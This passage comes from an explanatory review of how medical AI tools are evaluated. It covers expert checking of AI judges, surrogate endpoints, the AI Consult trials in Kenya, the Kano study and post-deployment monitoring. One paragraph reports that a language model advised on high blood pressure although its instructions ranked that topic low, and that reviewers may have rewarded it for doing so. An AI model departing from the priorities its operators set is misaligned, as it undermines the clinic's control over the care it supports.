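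Random routing is an even more important assumption. Hospitals normally send patients to the specialist who seems most relevant, and a program's wrong answer is likely to be in a field that seems relevant too. If specialists ruled out the program's answer in half of the cases it got wrong, instead of a third, q would be 0.85 and the estimated accuracy would be 55%. If the hospital never asked the specialist whose field the program had chosen, q would be 1 and the estimated accuracy would be 100%.

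The evaluator can guarantee random routing by drawing lots to choose the specialist, but most specialists will then see cases outside their field. Each case must also have exactly one right answer among the options. Patients who have both heart disease and diabetes break this rule, and so do patients whose illness is not on the list. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap. They suggest extending the method with existing techniques for noisy or multiple complementary labels.

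Experts can also save time by writing rules instead of examining cases. Pugh (2024), in *Weakly-Supervised Evaluation of Medical AI Systems*, combined rules from clinicians to label existing patient data. Pugh then used the most confident labels to put bounds on the sensitivity and specificity of systems that suppress clinical alarms, and the bounds contained the true values for the systems tested. But clinicians often find it hard to write such rules for images and other complex data, so the method may be less useful for chest X-rays.

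### Choosing which answers to check

With only 200 expert checks available, it makes sense to use more of them where the AI judge is least reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the AI judge grades every answer and experts then grade a sample chosen by a known rule. The sample can include more of the types of answer where AI and human grades are hard to match.

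For example, suppose half of 10,000 answers concern routine problems, where the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other half concern pregnancy, where it is 0.5. Splitting 200 expert checks equally gives a margin of error of about 5.3 points. Using 57 checks on the routine answers and 143 on the pregnancy answers reduces it to about 4.9, the same reduction as adding 37 checks to the equal split.

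The evaluator must then weight the results to match the full set of answers. If the judge scores routine answers 2 points too high and pregnancy answers 20 points too high, its average error is 11 points, because the two groups are equally large in the full set. An unweighted average over the 200 checked answers would give about 15 points, because pregnancy answers are overrepresented among them.

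Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a similar rule for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Under this rule, experts in the opening example would check about 140 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. That split gives a margin of 7.6 points, compared with 8.5 for 100 of each, but is hardly better than a random sample. The evaluator also cannot know which answers are wrong before the experts grade them.

Every answer must have some chance of reaching an expert, whatever the selection rule. Sending experts only the answers the judge rejects would be another case of partial verification, and sending only those it judges with low confidence would miss its high-confidence mistakes.

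*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies evaluations that choose which answers people check as the results come in. The share of answers sent to people could fall to zero without making the results invalid only if the automated judge were perfect. Otherwise, people have to keep checking a sample, though a good judge can reduce the number of checks needed.

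Checking a small random share of answers still reveals little about rare errors. Suppose the judge passes 8,000 answers and experts check 100 of them at random without finding a mistake. At 95% confidence, the error rate among the passed answers could still be as high as 3%, or about 240 wrong answers. If some of those could seriously harm a patient, the programme would need many more checks, or extra checks on the types of question where a mistake would be most dangerous.

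## Do proxy outcomes show whether patients benefit?

High grades for written advice, such as those in the Rwandan study, do not show that patients get better. An evaluator could instead track what happens to patients once a clinic starts using a system, without needing experts to judge individual answers. But deaths and other serious outcomes are rare in primary care, and some take years to appear.

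Evaluators often measure a proxy outcome in place of the result they care about because it is easier to observe. Examples include the quality of medical notes, the choice of drugs and a patient's blood pressure. Medical statisticians call a proxy outcome a surrogate endpoint. Health researchers call it a process measure if it describes what the clinic did rather than how the patient fared.

### When can a proxy stand in for the outcome?

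Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A proxy is valid if testing whether a treatment changes the proxy is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the proxy and T the true outcome. Leaving out the timing of events, which Prentice also models, the definition comes down to two conditions:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

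P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The first line is usually called Prentice's condition. It means that once we know the proxy, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. For example, two patients with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of a heart attack, whichever drug each takes. The second line means that knowing the proxy helps us predict the outcome.

If both lines hold, a treatment cannot change the outcome without changing the proxy. A change in the proxy also implies a change in the outcome, unless its effects on different patients cancel out.

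Whether a proxy is valid depends on which treatments the evaluator compares. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure. It would be unsuitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, because they prevent heart disease in a different way. Similarly, good medical notes might be a valid proxy for patient benefit when evaluating one AI tool but not another.

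A correlation between the proxy and the outcome is not enough to show that patients benefit. Suppose a clinic rates its notes as good or poor and counts the patients who are still ill after two weeks.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Good notes | 10 of 500 still ill (2%) | 32 of 800 still ill (4%) |
| Poor notes | 30 of 500 still ill (6%) | 16 of 200 still ill (8%) |
| All patients | 40 of 1,000 still ill (4%) | 48 of 1,000 still ill (4.8%) |

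The tool raises the share of good notes from 50% to 80%, and patients with good notes do better with or without the tool. Yet more patients stay ill with the tool. Perhaps using it takes up time that clinicians used to spend examining people, which adds two percentage points to everyone's risk. Prentice's condition fails because a patient with good notes has a 2% risk of staying ill without the tool and a 4% risk with it. An evaluator who looked only at the notes would expect 28 patients to stay ill with the tool, but 48 do.

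Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a real case, in which a drug was approved because it suppressed ventricular arrhythmias, abnormal heart rhythms associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a treatment can affect the outcome directly, for instance through long-term toxicity, in ways the proxy does not capture.

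In the best-known failure of a proxy in medical AI, a commercial program meant to find patients with complex health needs predicted their future medical costs instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the program, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

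Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The problem has the same form as a failure of Prentice's condition, with race in place of treatment. Among patients with the same predicted cost, race was still associated with how sick they were. Checking the predictions against actual costs could not have revealed this, because the costs reflected unequal access to care.

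### A Kenyan tool judged by its notes

AI Consult is a tool built into the electronic medical record of Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer fills in the record, the language model GPT-4o checks each part in the background, but the officer makes every decision. A green mark means there are no concerns, a yellow mark means there is advice the officer can open, and a red mark means there is a warning the officer must read before continuing.

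In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half of the officers at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a one-month settling-in period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer for every 14 visits.

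Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

The physicians saw only the written record, which is also what the tool works on. Suppose an officer asks how long a child has been coughing but forgets to write down the answer. If the tool prompts the officer to add it, the record improves but the child's care doesn't change. History-taking errors fell the most (32%), which is consistent with better record-keeping but also with officers asking better questions.

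The raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two groups, so it probably did not produce this one. A shared preference for fuller notes could have produced it, because the raters would have scored the AI group better for thorough writing.

Managers also pressed officers to resolve the tool's warnings. After the first month, they tracked how often each officer left a red warning unresolved and told officers how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the first month, before this campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4% and not statistically significant. Korom and colleagues conclude that a tool needs active promotion to be useful. The same pattern could appear if officers learned to write notes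 that passed the tool's checks, though independent physicians also had to find those notes convincing.

The reduction in treatment errors was 22% when GPT-4.1 rated the records and 13% when the physicians did. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study, selected the physicians and employed several of the authors.

### The same tool judged by its patients

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial of a nearly identical version of AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

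The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had used the tool. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, so even this outcome depended partly on expert opinion.

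The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating (its probability divided by the probability of not getting one) were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. All three differences were statistically significant.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

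Some decisions that researchers counted did not improve either. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. The trial found no clear differences in the use of malaria drugs or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

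### Why do the raw and adjusted results disagree?

The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which slightly favors working without the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favors the tool. Adjustment can reverse the direction like this when the two groups are unevenly spread across clinics with different failure rates.

The groups in this trial were uneven, partly because the researchers randomized officers rather than patients. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401.

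Suppose there were only two clinics, and the tool prevented a quarter of treatment failures at each:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4%) | 75 of 2,500 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) | 9 of 1,500 (0.6%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool looks slightly harmful overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where more treatments fail. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. The trial's adjustment works similarly and also accounts for differences between officers.

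Agweyu and colleagues do not report the number of failures in each group at each clinic, so readers cannot check how much of the reversal this explains. They do report that the estimated effect favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not show that the tool worked, because it is consistent with the tool preventing about a quarter of treatment failures or none.

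### How many patients would it take?

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. For smaller effects or rarer outcomes, a trial needs many more patients. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool, then:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

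Death and hospitalization are the outcomes that matter most. They affected 17 patients without the tool (about 0.36%) and 14 with it. If the tool cut the rate by a quarter, from 0.36% to 0.27%, the calculation would be:

7.85 × (0.00359 + 0.00269) / 0.0009² ≈ 61,000 patients per group

The table compares this with other outcomes. The last row uses the rates of treatment errors implied by the study by Korom and colleagues.

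| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospitalization | 0.36% to 0.27% | 61,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| Treatment error in the record | 56.6% to 49.4% | 750 |

These figures apply only if patients' results are independent. But patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. Doing the same for death or hospitalization would give about 91,000 patients per group, or 183,000 in total. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave a figure of about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The number needed depends on the size of the effect and on how similar the results of each officer's patients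 are.

Penda sees about 400,000 patients a year, so it could find enough patients, but finding enough officers would be harder. The multiplier, called the design effect, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same correction as for AI judges with correlated errors. Here m is the number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of patients who see the same officer. With about 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 implies a ρ of about 0.006. At that correlation, 103 officers could never provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients, however many people they treated. The correlation may be lower for deaths and hospitalizations, but a trial of these outcomes would probably still need many more officers than Penda employs.

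### Two examinations of every patient in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a similar kind of tool at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. They wanted to compare several ways of measuring its effect on the same patients. Each of the 660 patients went through these steps:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
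2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it.
3. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. For the last two conditions, they tested only certain groups, such as adults for anemia.
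5. The physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, with two reviewers for each patient. Comparing two plans for the same patient avoids the imbalance between clinics that complicated the Kenyan trial.

Because of a software error, the on-site physicians always saw the original plan first until late February 2025. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used only the later ratings, which cover about 450 patients.

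The health workers liked the tool. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The other measures were less favorable:

| Measure | Original plans | Change after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error, according to on-site physicians (450 patients) | 64.2% | −0.9 points |
| Wrong treatment for a tested condition, according to laboratory results | 7.4% | −0.4 points |
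| Plans with an error, according to academic reviewers (59 patients) | 63.4% | −15.8 points |
| Plans with an error, according to on-site physicians (same 59 patients) | 93.2% | −3.6 points |

Only the academic reviewers saw a statistically significant improvement. The on-site physicians found slightly fewer plans with missing drugs or care instructions, but they also found more useless tests. The tool may have prevented a few of the most harmful errors, whose rate fell by about one percentage point.

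The 59 patients were not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academic reviewers and on-site physicians differed by 12.2 points on these patients, which is about 1.9 standard errors if their ratings were independent, so chance could explain some of the gap. But the two groups also disagreed about which plan would do less harm. The academic reviewers chose the revised plan about three times as often as the original, while the on-site physicians chose the original slightly more often.

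### What did the laboratory tests show?

The laboratory results provide a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. They also largely avoid partial verification, because the research staff offered tests to eligible patients with symptoms even if no clinician had ordered them. The table shows how many people with and without each condition the health workers would have tested. It leaves out patients whose results were missing and counts those without relevant symptoms as not having the condition.

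| | Patients with the condition | Of these, tested before and after AI advice | Patients without it tested before and after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13, then 12 | 300, then 278 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2, then 3 | 25, then 38 |
| Anemia | 49 | 4, then 5 | 37, then 60 |

The advice avoided some unnecessary malaria tests, but it added 36 negative tests for the other two conditions and found only two more cases. The revised plans missed one malaria case because of a health worker's mistake. The model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

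The on-site physicians were also an imperfect reference standard. They ordered a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anemia, no more than the health workers had before the AI's advice. They might therefore have mistaken an improvement in anemia detection for unnecessary testing. The laboratory results do not suggest that they missed many such improvements, since the health workers detected only one more case with their revised plans.

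### Why did the reviewers disagree?

A reviewer who reads only the notes cannot see what the health worker failed to ask or write down. The on-site physicians had examined the patients themselves, so they could notice when a well-written plan addressed the wrong problem. This could explain why the advice impressed the academic reviewers more.

However, the academic reviewers had more training and may have known more about long-term risks. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often led health workers to do more for these patients, and the academic reviewers expected this extra care to help more than the on-site physicians did. The on-site physicians may have thought that the extra care did not address the reason for the visit, that the patient would not keep up the treatment, or that the treatment would not work.

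The model's instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority, to be addressed only when there were signs of a severe heart condition. In the sample response that Abaluck and colleagues printed, the model gave advice about it anyway. The academic reviewers may therefore have rewarded the model for departing from the clinic's priorities. Whether this departure was good for patients depends on whether those priorities were right.

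The researchers also considered whether the physicians had guessed which plan had AI help and marked it down. When the physicians guessed, they were right 58% of the time. But they tended to prefer the plan they believed had AI help, and adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

The model may also have given poor advice because the health workers' notes left out important information. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health workers' descriptions of symptoms and examinations with the physicians' own and ran the model again. Its advice about laboratory tests moved closer to what the physicians had ordered, but its advice about drugs did not clearly improve. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

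### Could health workers tell good advice from bad?

The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away. They were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good advice, as measured against the physicians' plans.

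GPT-5 did the sorting, so these figures depend on an AI judge. They also count a suggestion as bad whenever the physician disagreed with it. Still, they suggest that approval from health workers is a poor proxy for the quality of advice. The health workers reported an error by the model after only 0.5% of visits, but 56% of them agreed in a final survey that it had made errors. Reporting an error after a visit required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them.

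The ratings and laboratory tests in Kano do not show whether the tool would have made patients healthier, because the physicians treated everyone for ethical reasons and nobody received the care in the health workers' plans. The study can therefore show that proxies give conflicting results, but not which one best predicts recovery.

### The case for process measures

The strongest practical reason to measure processes is that it takes far fewer patients, as the sample-size table shows. A few thousand records can show whether a tool changes what clinicians write and prescribe, but a trial of deaths might need nearly 200,000 patients and take so long that the model would be out of date. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, which many newer models have since surpassed.

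A short trial can also miss benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool flagged his raised heart rate, so Njeri listened to his heart and heard an unusual sound. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial might not have recorded a failure.

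Many patients in primary care would also recover no matter what the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, another co-author of the trial, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore have only small effects on outcomes. A process measure can detect such improvements even if they don't show up in the outcome data.

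Researchers can use a process measure as evidence without treating it as a full substitute for the outcome. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* (2020), a statistical guide in the medical journal *JAMA*, notes that measures such as tumor response can be useful supporting evidence in cancer trials even when nobody has established them as valid surrogates.

### The case against them

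The strongest evidence against process measures comes from a trial that did not involve AI. The BetterBirth program in Uttar Pradesh, India, coached birth attendants for eight months in using a World Health Organization checklist. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* reports results for 157,145 mothers and their newborns at 60 pairs of health facilities. Two months after the program began, attendants at the coached facilities carried out 73% of 18 essential practices, compared with 42% at the others.

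Yet 15.1% of births at the coached facilities led to a death or a serious complication for the mother within seven days, compared with 15.3% at the others. The 95% interval for the relative risk was 0.83 to 1.18. This result rules out a large benefit much more firmly than the Kenyan trial could.

The practices had looked like a good proxy. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* analyzed 3,274 of the births that researchers had observed directly. Each additional practice was associated with 18% lower odds that the baby would be stillborn or die within a week. Attendants who followed more practices may also have had more skill, better equipment or healthier patients. In that case, coaching could get attendants to follow more practices without changing what kept babies alive.

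Medical notes seem even more vulnerable to this problem than birth practices, because an AI tool can improve a note without changing the patient's care, while a birth attendant has to do something to the mother or baby to complete most of the practices. Managers add to the risk when they rank staff by the proxy, as Penda did with red warnings, because this gives staff a reason to improve the score in whatever way is easiest.

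An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing a proxy that the tool cannot improve through better writing. Blood pressure would be a good choice for the disagreement in Kano. In a new trial, health workers could treat patients according to their own plans, with or without the model's advice, and a nurse could measure the patients' blood pressure several months later. This trial would require no expert reviewers and far fewer patients than one that measured deaths. It would show whether the additional treatment that the academic reviewers favored lowered blood pressure, or whether the on-site physicians were right to expect little from it.

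## How can failures be noticed after deployment?

A tool that does well in a trial can get worse later. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled patients for about three months, but a clinic may use such a tool for years. Post-deployment surveillance, which means checking a system repeatedly after it has entered use, is still uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which only 9% of the tools had a surveillance plan.

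### What can change?

| What changes | Example | Can a clinic see it without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | More of the patients are children | Yes, by comparing new cases with old ones |
| The relation between inputs and truth | A new virus causes a fever that looks like malaria | No, because the cases may look the same as before |
| The system | The supplier replaces the model | Yes, by running old cases again and comparing the answers |

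Statisticians call a change in the relation between inputs and truth concept drift. Prevalence shift usually changes the inputs as well as this relation.

AI Consult itself has changed a good deal. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version in which the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, one of which Penda added partway through the evaluation. In the later studies, the tool checked records automatically in the background. Penda knew about these changes because it made them. But a company that hosts a language model can update it without telling the clinics that use it. Such an update doesn't change the patients, so monitoring them for changes won't reveal it.

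### Statistical tests on inputs

The simplest alarm compares recent patients with earlier ones:

1. Choose some details that the clinic records for every case, such as age, temperature or the brightness of the film.
2. Store these details for a reference batch from a period when the program worked well.
3. Collect a new batch, such as the past month's patients.
4. Measure how far apart the two batches are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the shares of patients below any given value.
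5. Raise an alarm if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

With 200 patients in each batch, the test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 14 percentage points. This would happen if, for example, 45% of the earlier patients and 65% of the recent ones were under ten years old.

With 10,000 patients in each batch, a gap of 2 points is enough to trigger an alarm, so a busy hospital will get alarms for differences too small to matter. Running many tests also causes false alarms. A clinic that tests 20 unrelated details at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each time. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control these false alarms.

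Even when an alarm correctly detects a change in the inputs, the program may not be doing worse. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 39 sources and calls the relation between such changes and performance "highly unpredictable". Only 9 of the 39 described a method that someone had tested or used in a clinic. Tests on inputs will also miss a new virus that produces the same symptoms in the same kinds of patients.

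### D3M: disagreement on new cases

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, try to avoid alarms about harmless changes. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data. These models mostly agree on familiar cases. On unfamiliar ones they may give different answers, because the training data left those answers open. D3M works as follows:

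1. The developers train the program with a special final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each case. They can then draw many slightly different versions of its answers.
2. They take a random batch of held-out cases from the original setting and find the version that disagrees most often with the program's main answers. They record its disagreement rate.
3. They repeat this for many batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
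4. After deployment, the monitor calculates the same figure for a batch of new, unlabelled cases.
5. It raises an alarm if the figure is as high as the top 5% of the normal ones.

Suppose the most dissenting version disagrees on 8 or more films in only 5% of normal batches of 50. If it disagrees on 12 films in a new batch, the monitor raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, false alarms should occur in at most 5% of batches, or up to two or three a year for a clinic that tests weekly.

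Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data where performance had dropped. The table shows how often each method detected the drop. Detectron also uses disagreement, while the last two methods compare the inputs.

| | Heart disease records | New photographs of familiar objects | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, 10 cases | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M, 50 cases | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, 50 cases | 82% | 83% | 96% |
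| Classifier trained to tell old cases from new, 50 cases | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, 50 cases | 27% | 5% | 69% |

D3M was more consistent than the input tests, but Detectron did better on two of the three datasets. D3M's averages also exclude runs where it raised too many false alarms on familiar data, so a hospital that installed it might see worse results.

The most useful test for a hospital involved a program that uses patient records to predict death within 14 days. The patients had changed gradually since 2017, but the program's performance had barely fallen. D3M raised no alarms, whereas methods that measure the distance between old and new data raised many. The researchers also trained a program on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, which did reduce its performance. D3M detected the drop more often as the share of older patients rose.

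D3M can detect a decline only if a change in the inputs causes it. If a new virus looks exactly like malaria, the versions will disagree no more than before, even though they are now often wrong. The versions could also all make the same confident mistake about a group missing from the training data. D3M does not yet work for language models that simply answer a prompt, so it cannot monitor tools like AI Consult.

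### The Ensemble Monitoring Model

D3M judges a batch of cases, so it cannot tell a doctor which answer to doubt. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a Stanford method that checks each case. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) monitors software that looks for bleeding in the brain:

1. Developers train five smaller models of different designs to detect brain bleeds, using labelled scans.
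2. The hospital runs each new scan through its main program and all five models.
3. EMM calculates the share of the five that agree with the program.
4. The radiologist sees whether to have more, less or the usual confidence in the program's answer.

EMM works with commercial software whose inner workings are secret, because it needs only the program's answers. Fang and colleagues tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the program reported a bleed, EMM's alerts improved accuracy however common bleeds were. When the program found no bleed, the alerts helped a little if bleeds were common, but false alarms often outweighed the benefit when bleeds were rare.

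A made-up example shows why. Suppose the program misses 10% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. EMM raises an alert on 60% of the missed bleeds and 5% of the correct clearances. Out of 1,000 patients:

| | 30% have a bleed | 1% have a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the program misses | 30 | 1 |
| Alerts on missed bleeds | 18 | 0.6 |
| False alerts on healthy patients | 33 | 47 |

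The radiologist looks at about two false alerts for each missed bleed in the first hospital and nearly 80 in the second.

EMM tends to fail on very faint bleeds and on harmless features that look like bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult. If all six models miss the same faint bleed, the radiologist will see full agreement. EMM's performance varied with patients' gender, age and race. It also needs labelled scans for each new use, although performance improved little beyond about a quarter of the available training data. A hospital with radiologists can act on an alert immediately, but a clinic without one would have to send the scan elsewhere.

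### New patients or faulty data?

If the average temperature in a clinic's records falls, fewer patients may have a fever. The program is then receiving accurate data about different patients and may need retraining or recalibration. The fall could also come from a new form that lets staff skip the temperature, so that the software fills in a normal value. The program is then receiving false data about the same kinds of patients, and the clinic needs to repair the form.

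*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* measures what happens when an evaluator confuses a change in the population with a change in how data is recorded. It uses the example of a program that predicts which users of a music service will stop subscribing. One method, importance weighting, assumes that the users have changed. Another, optimal transport, assumes that only the recording has changed, so it matches each new record with an old one and reuses the old one's known outcome. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1.

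| What really happened | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded no activity for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, an evaluator would have done better to assume that performance had not changed.

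The proposed solution is to log faults as they occur, for example by marking every record whose data failed to arrive. The evaluator then reproduces the same faults in old labelled cases, reweights those cases to match the new population, and scores the program on them. Repeating the test with a fault repaired estimates how much the repair would help. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally gave better estimates than methods that ignored one of the two causes. But the method depends on somebody noticing the fault, and the data don't show that a thermometer is badly calibrated. Counting blank and repeated values is still an easy first check that requires no medical training.

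### Testing for a drop in accuracy

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals now check their programs by hand, irregularly and often after harm has occurred. They want monitoring to be "statistically valid", which means using tests with known error rates. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount τ (tau). It starts from the assumption that:

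old performance − new performance ≤ τ

It raises an alarm only if the new results would be very unlikely under this assumption. The hospital then looks for the patient groups most affected and collects labels from them to recalibrate the program.

Suppose a program was 90% accurate and the hospital accepts a drop of up to 5 points. Experts check 100 new answers and find 80 right. The hospital cannot yet conclude that accuracy is below 85%, because a program that is 85% accurate would do this badly about one time in ten. It could draw that conclusion if 160 out of 200 answers were right. With only 100 checks, the test would miss a real fall to 80% more than half the time, so failing to detect a drop is weak evidence that the program is safe.

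Known error rates make it harder to ignore a bad result or overreact to a harmless one. But the accuracy test needs labels, and Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the scarcity of labels is an unsolved problem. They also don't cover language models. Concept drift may not show up in the inputs, so a clinic that collects labels only when the inputs trigger an alarm could miss it. It is safer to send a few random cases to experts even when nothing seems wrong.

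Patient outcomes can also serve as labels, but Andersen and colleagues warn that a program can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a program warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 80 of them would have done so without treatment. If staff act on the warnings and prevent 50 of those 80 from deteriorating, those 50 warnings will look like false alarms in the records. Only 30 will look correct, so the program will seem less accurate than it was.

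### Re-running cases with known answers

A clinic can detect a change in the system itself by rerunning a fixed set of cases every month. Many image programs give the same answer to the same film every time, so even one changed answer suggests an update or a new setting. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the clinic has to know how much variation is normal.

Known answers also show whether the change improved the model. Suppose that, out of 200 cases, the updated model gets 18 wrong that the old one got right, and 6 right that the old one got wrong. If the update had no effect on overall accuracy, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

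*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of 200 invented patients with fever that a Nigerian clinic could use in this way. The set is based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 health centers in Oyo State. Six language models had to decide how urgently each patient needed care. None recommended local treatment for a patient who needed immediate referral, so all six scored 100% for safety.

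But two of the six scored near zero on accuracy because their answers did not follow the required format. A score that counts only one kind of dangerous mistake can be perfect for a model whose answers are useless. The 95% interval for the safety score is 96.4% to 100%, so a model could still send home about 1 in 28 of the sickest patients.

Tests of open-ended advice are harder to re-run because they have no answer key. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), panels of physicians rated answers to 507 Kenyan cases. After a model update, someone would have to grade the new answers, though an AI judge could pick out the ones that had changed most.

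A fixed set of cases cannot reveal a change in the clinic's patients. It can also become too easy, because cases sent to a model hosted by the supplier may end up in the training data. The clinic should keep some cases in reserve and replace the set from time to time.

### External quality assessment

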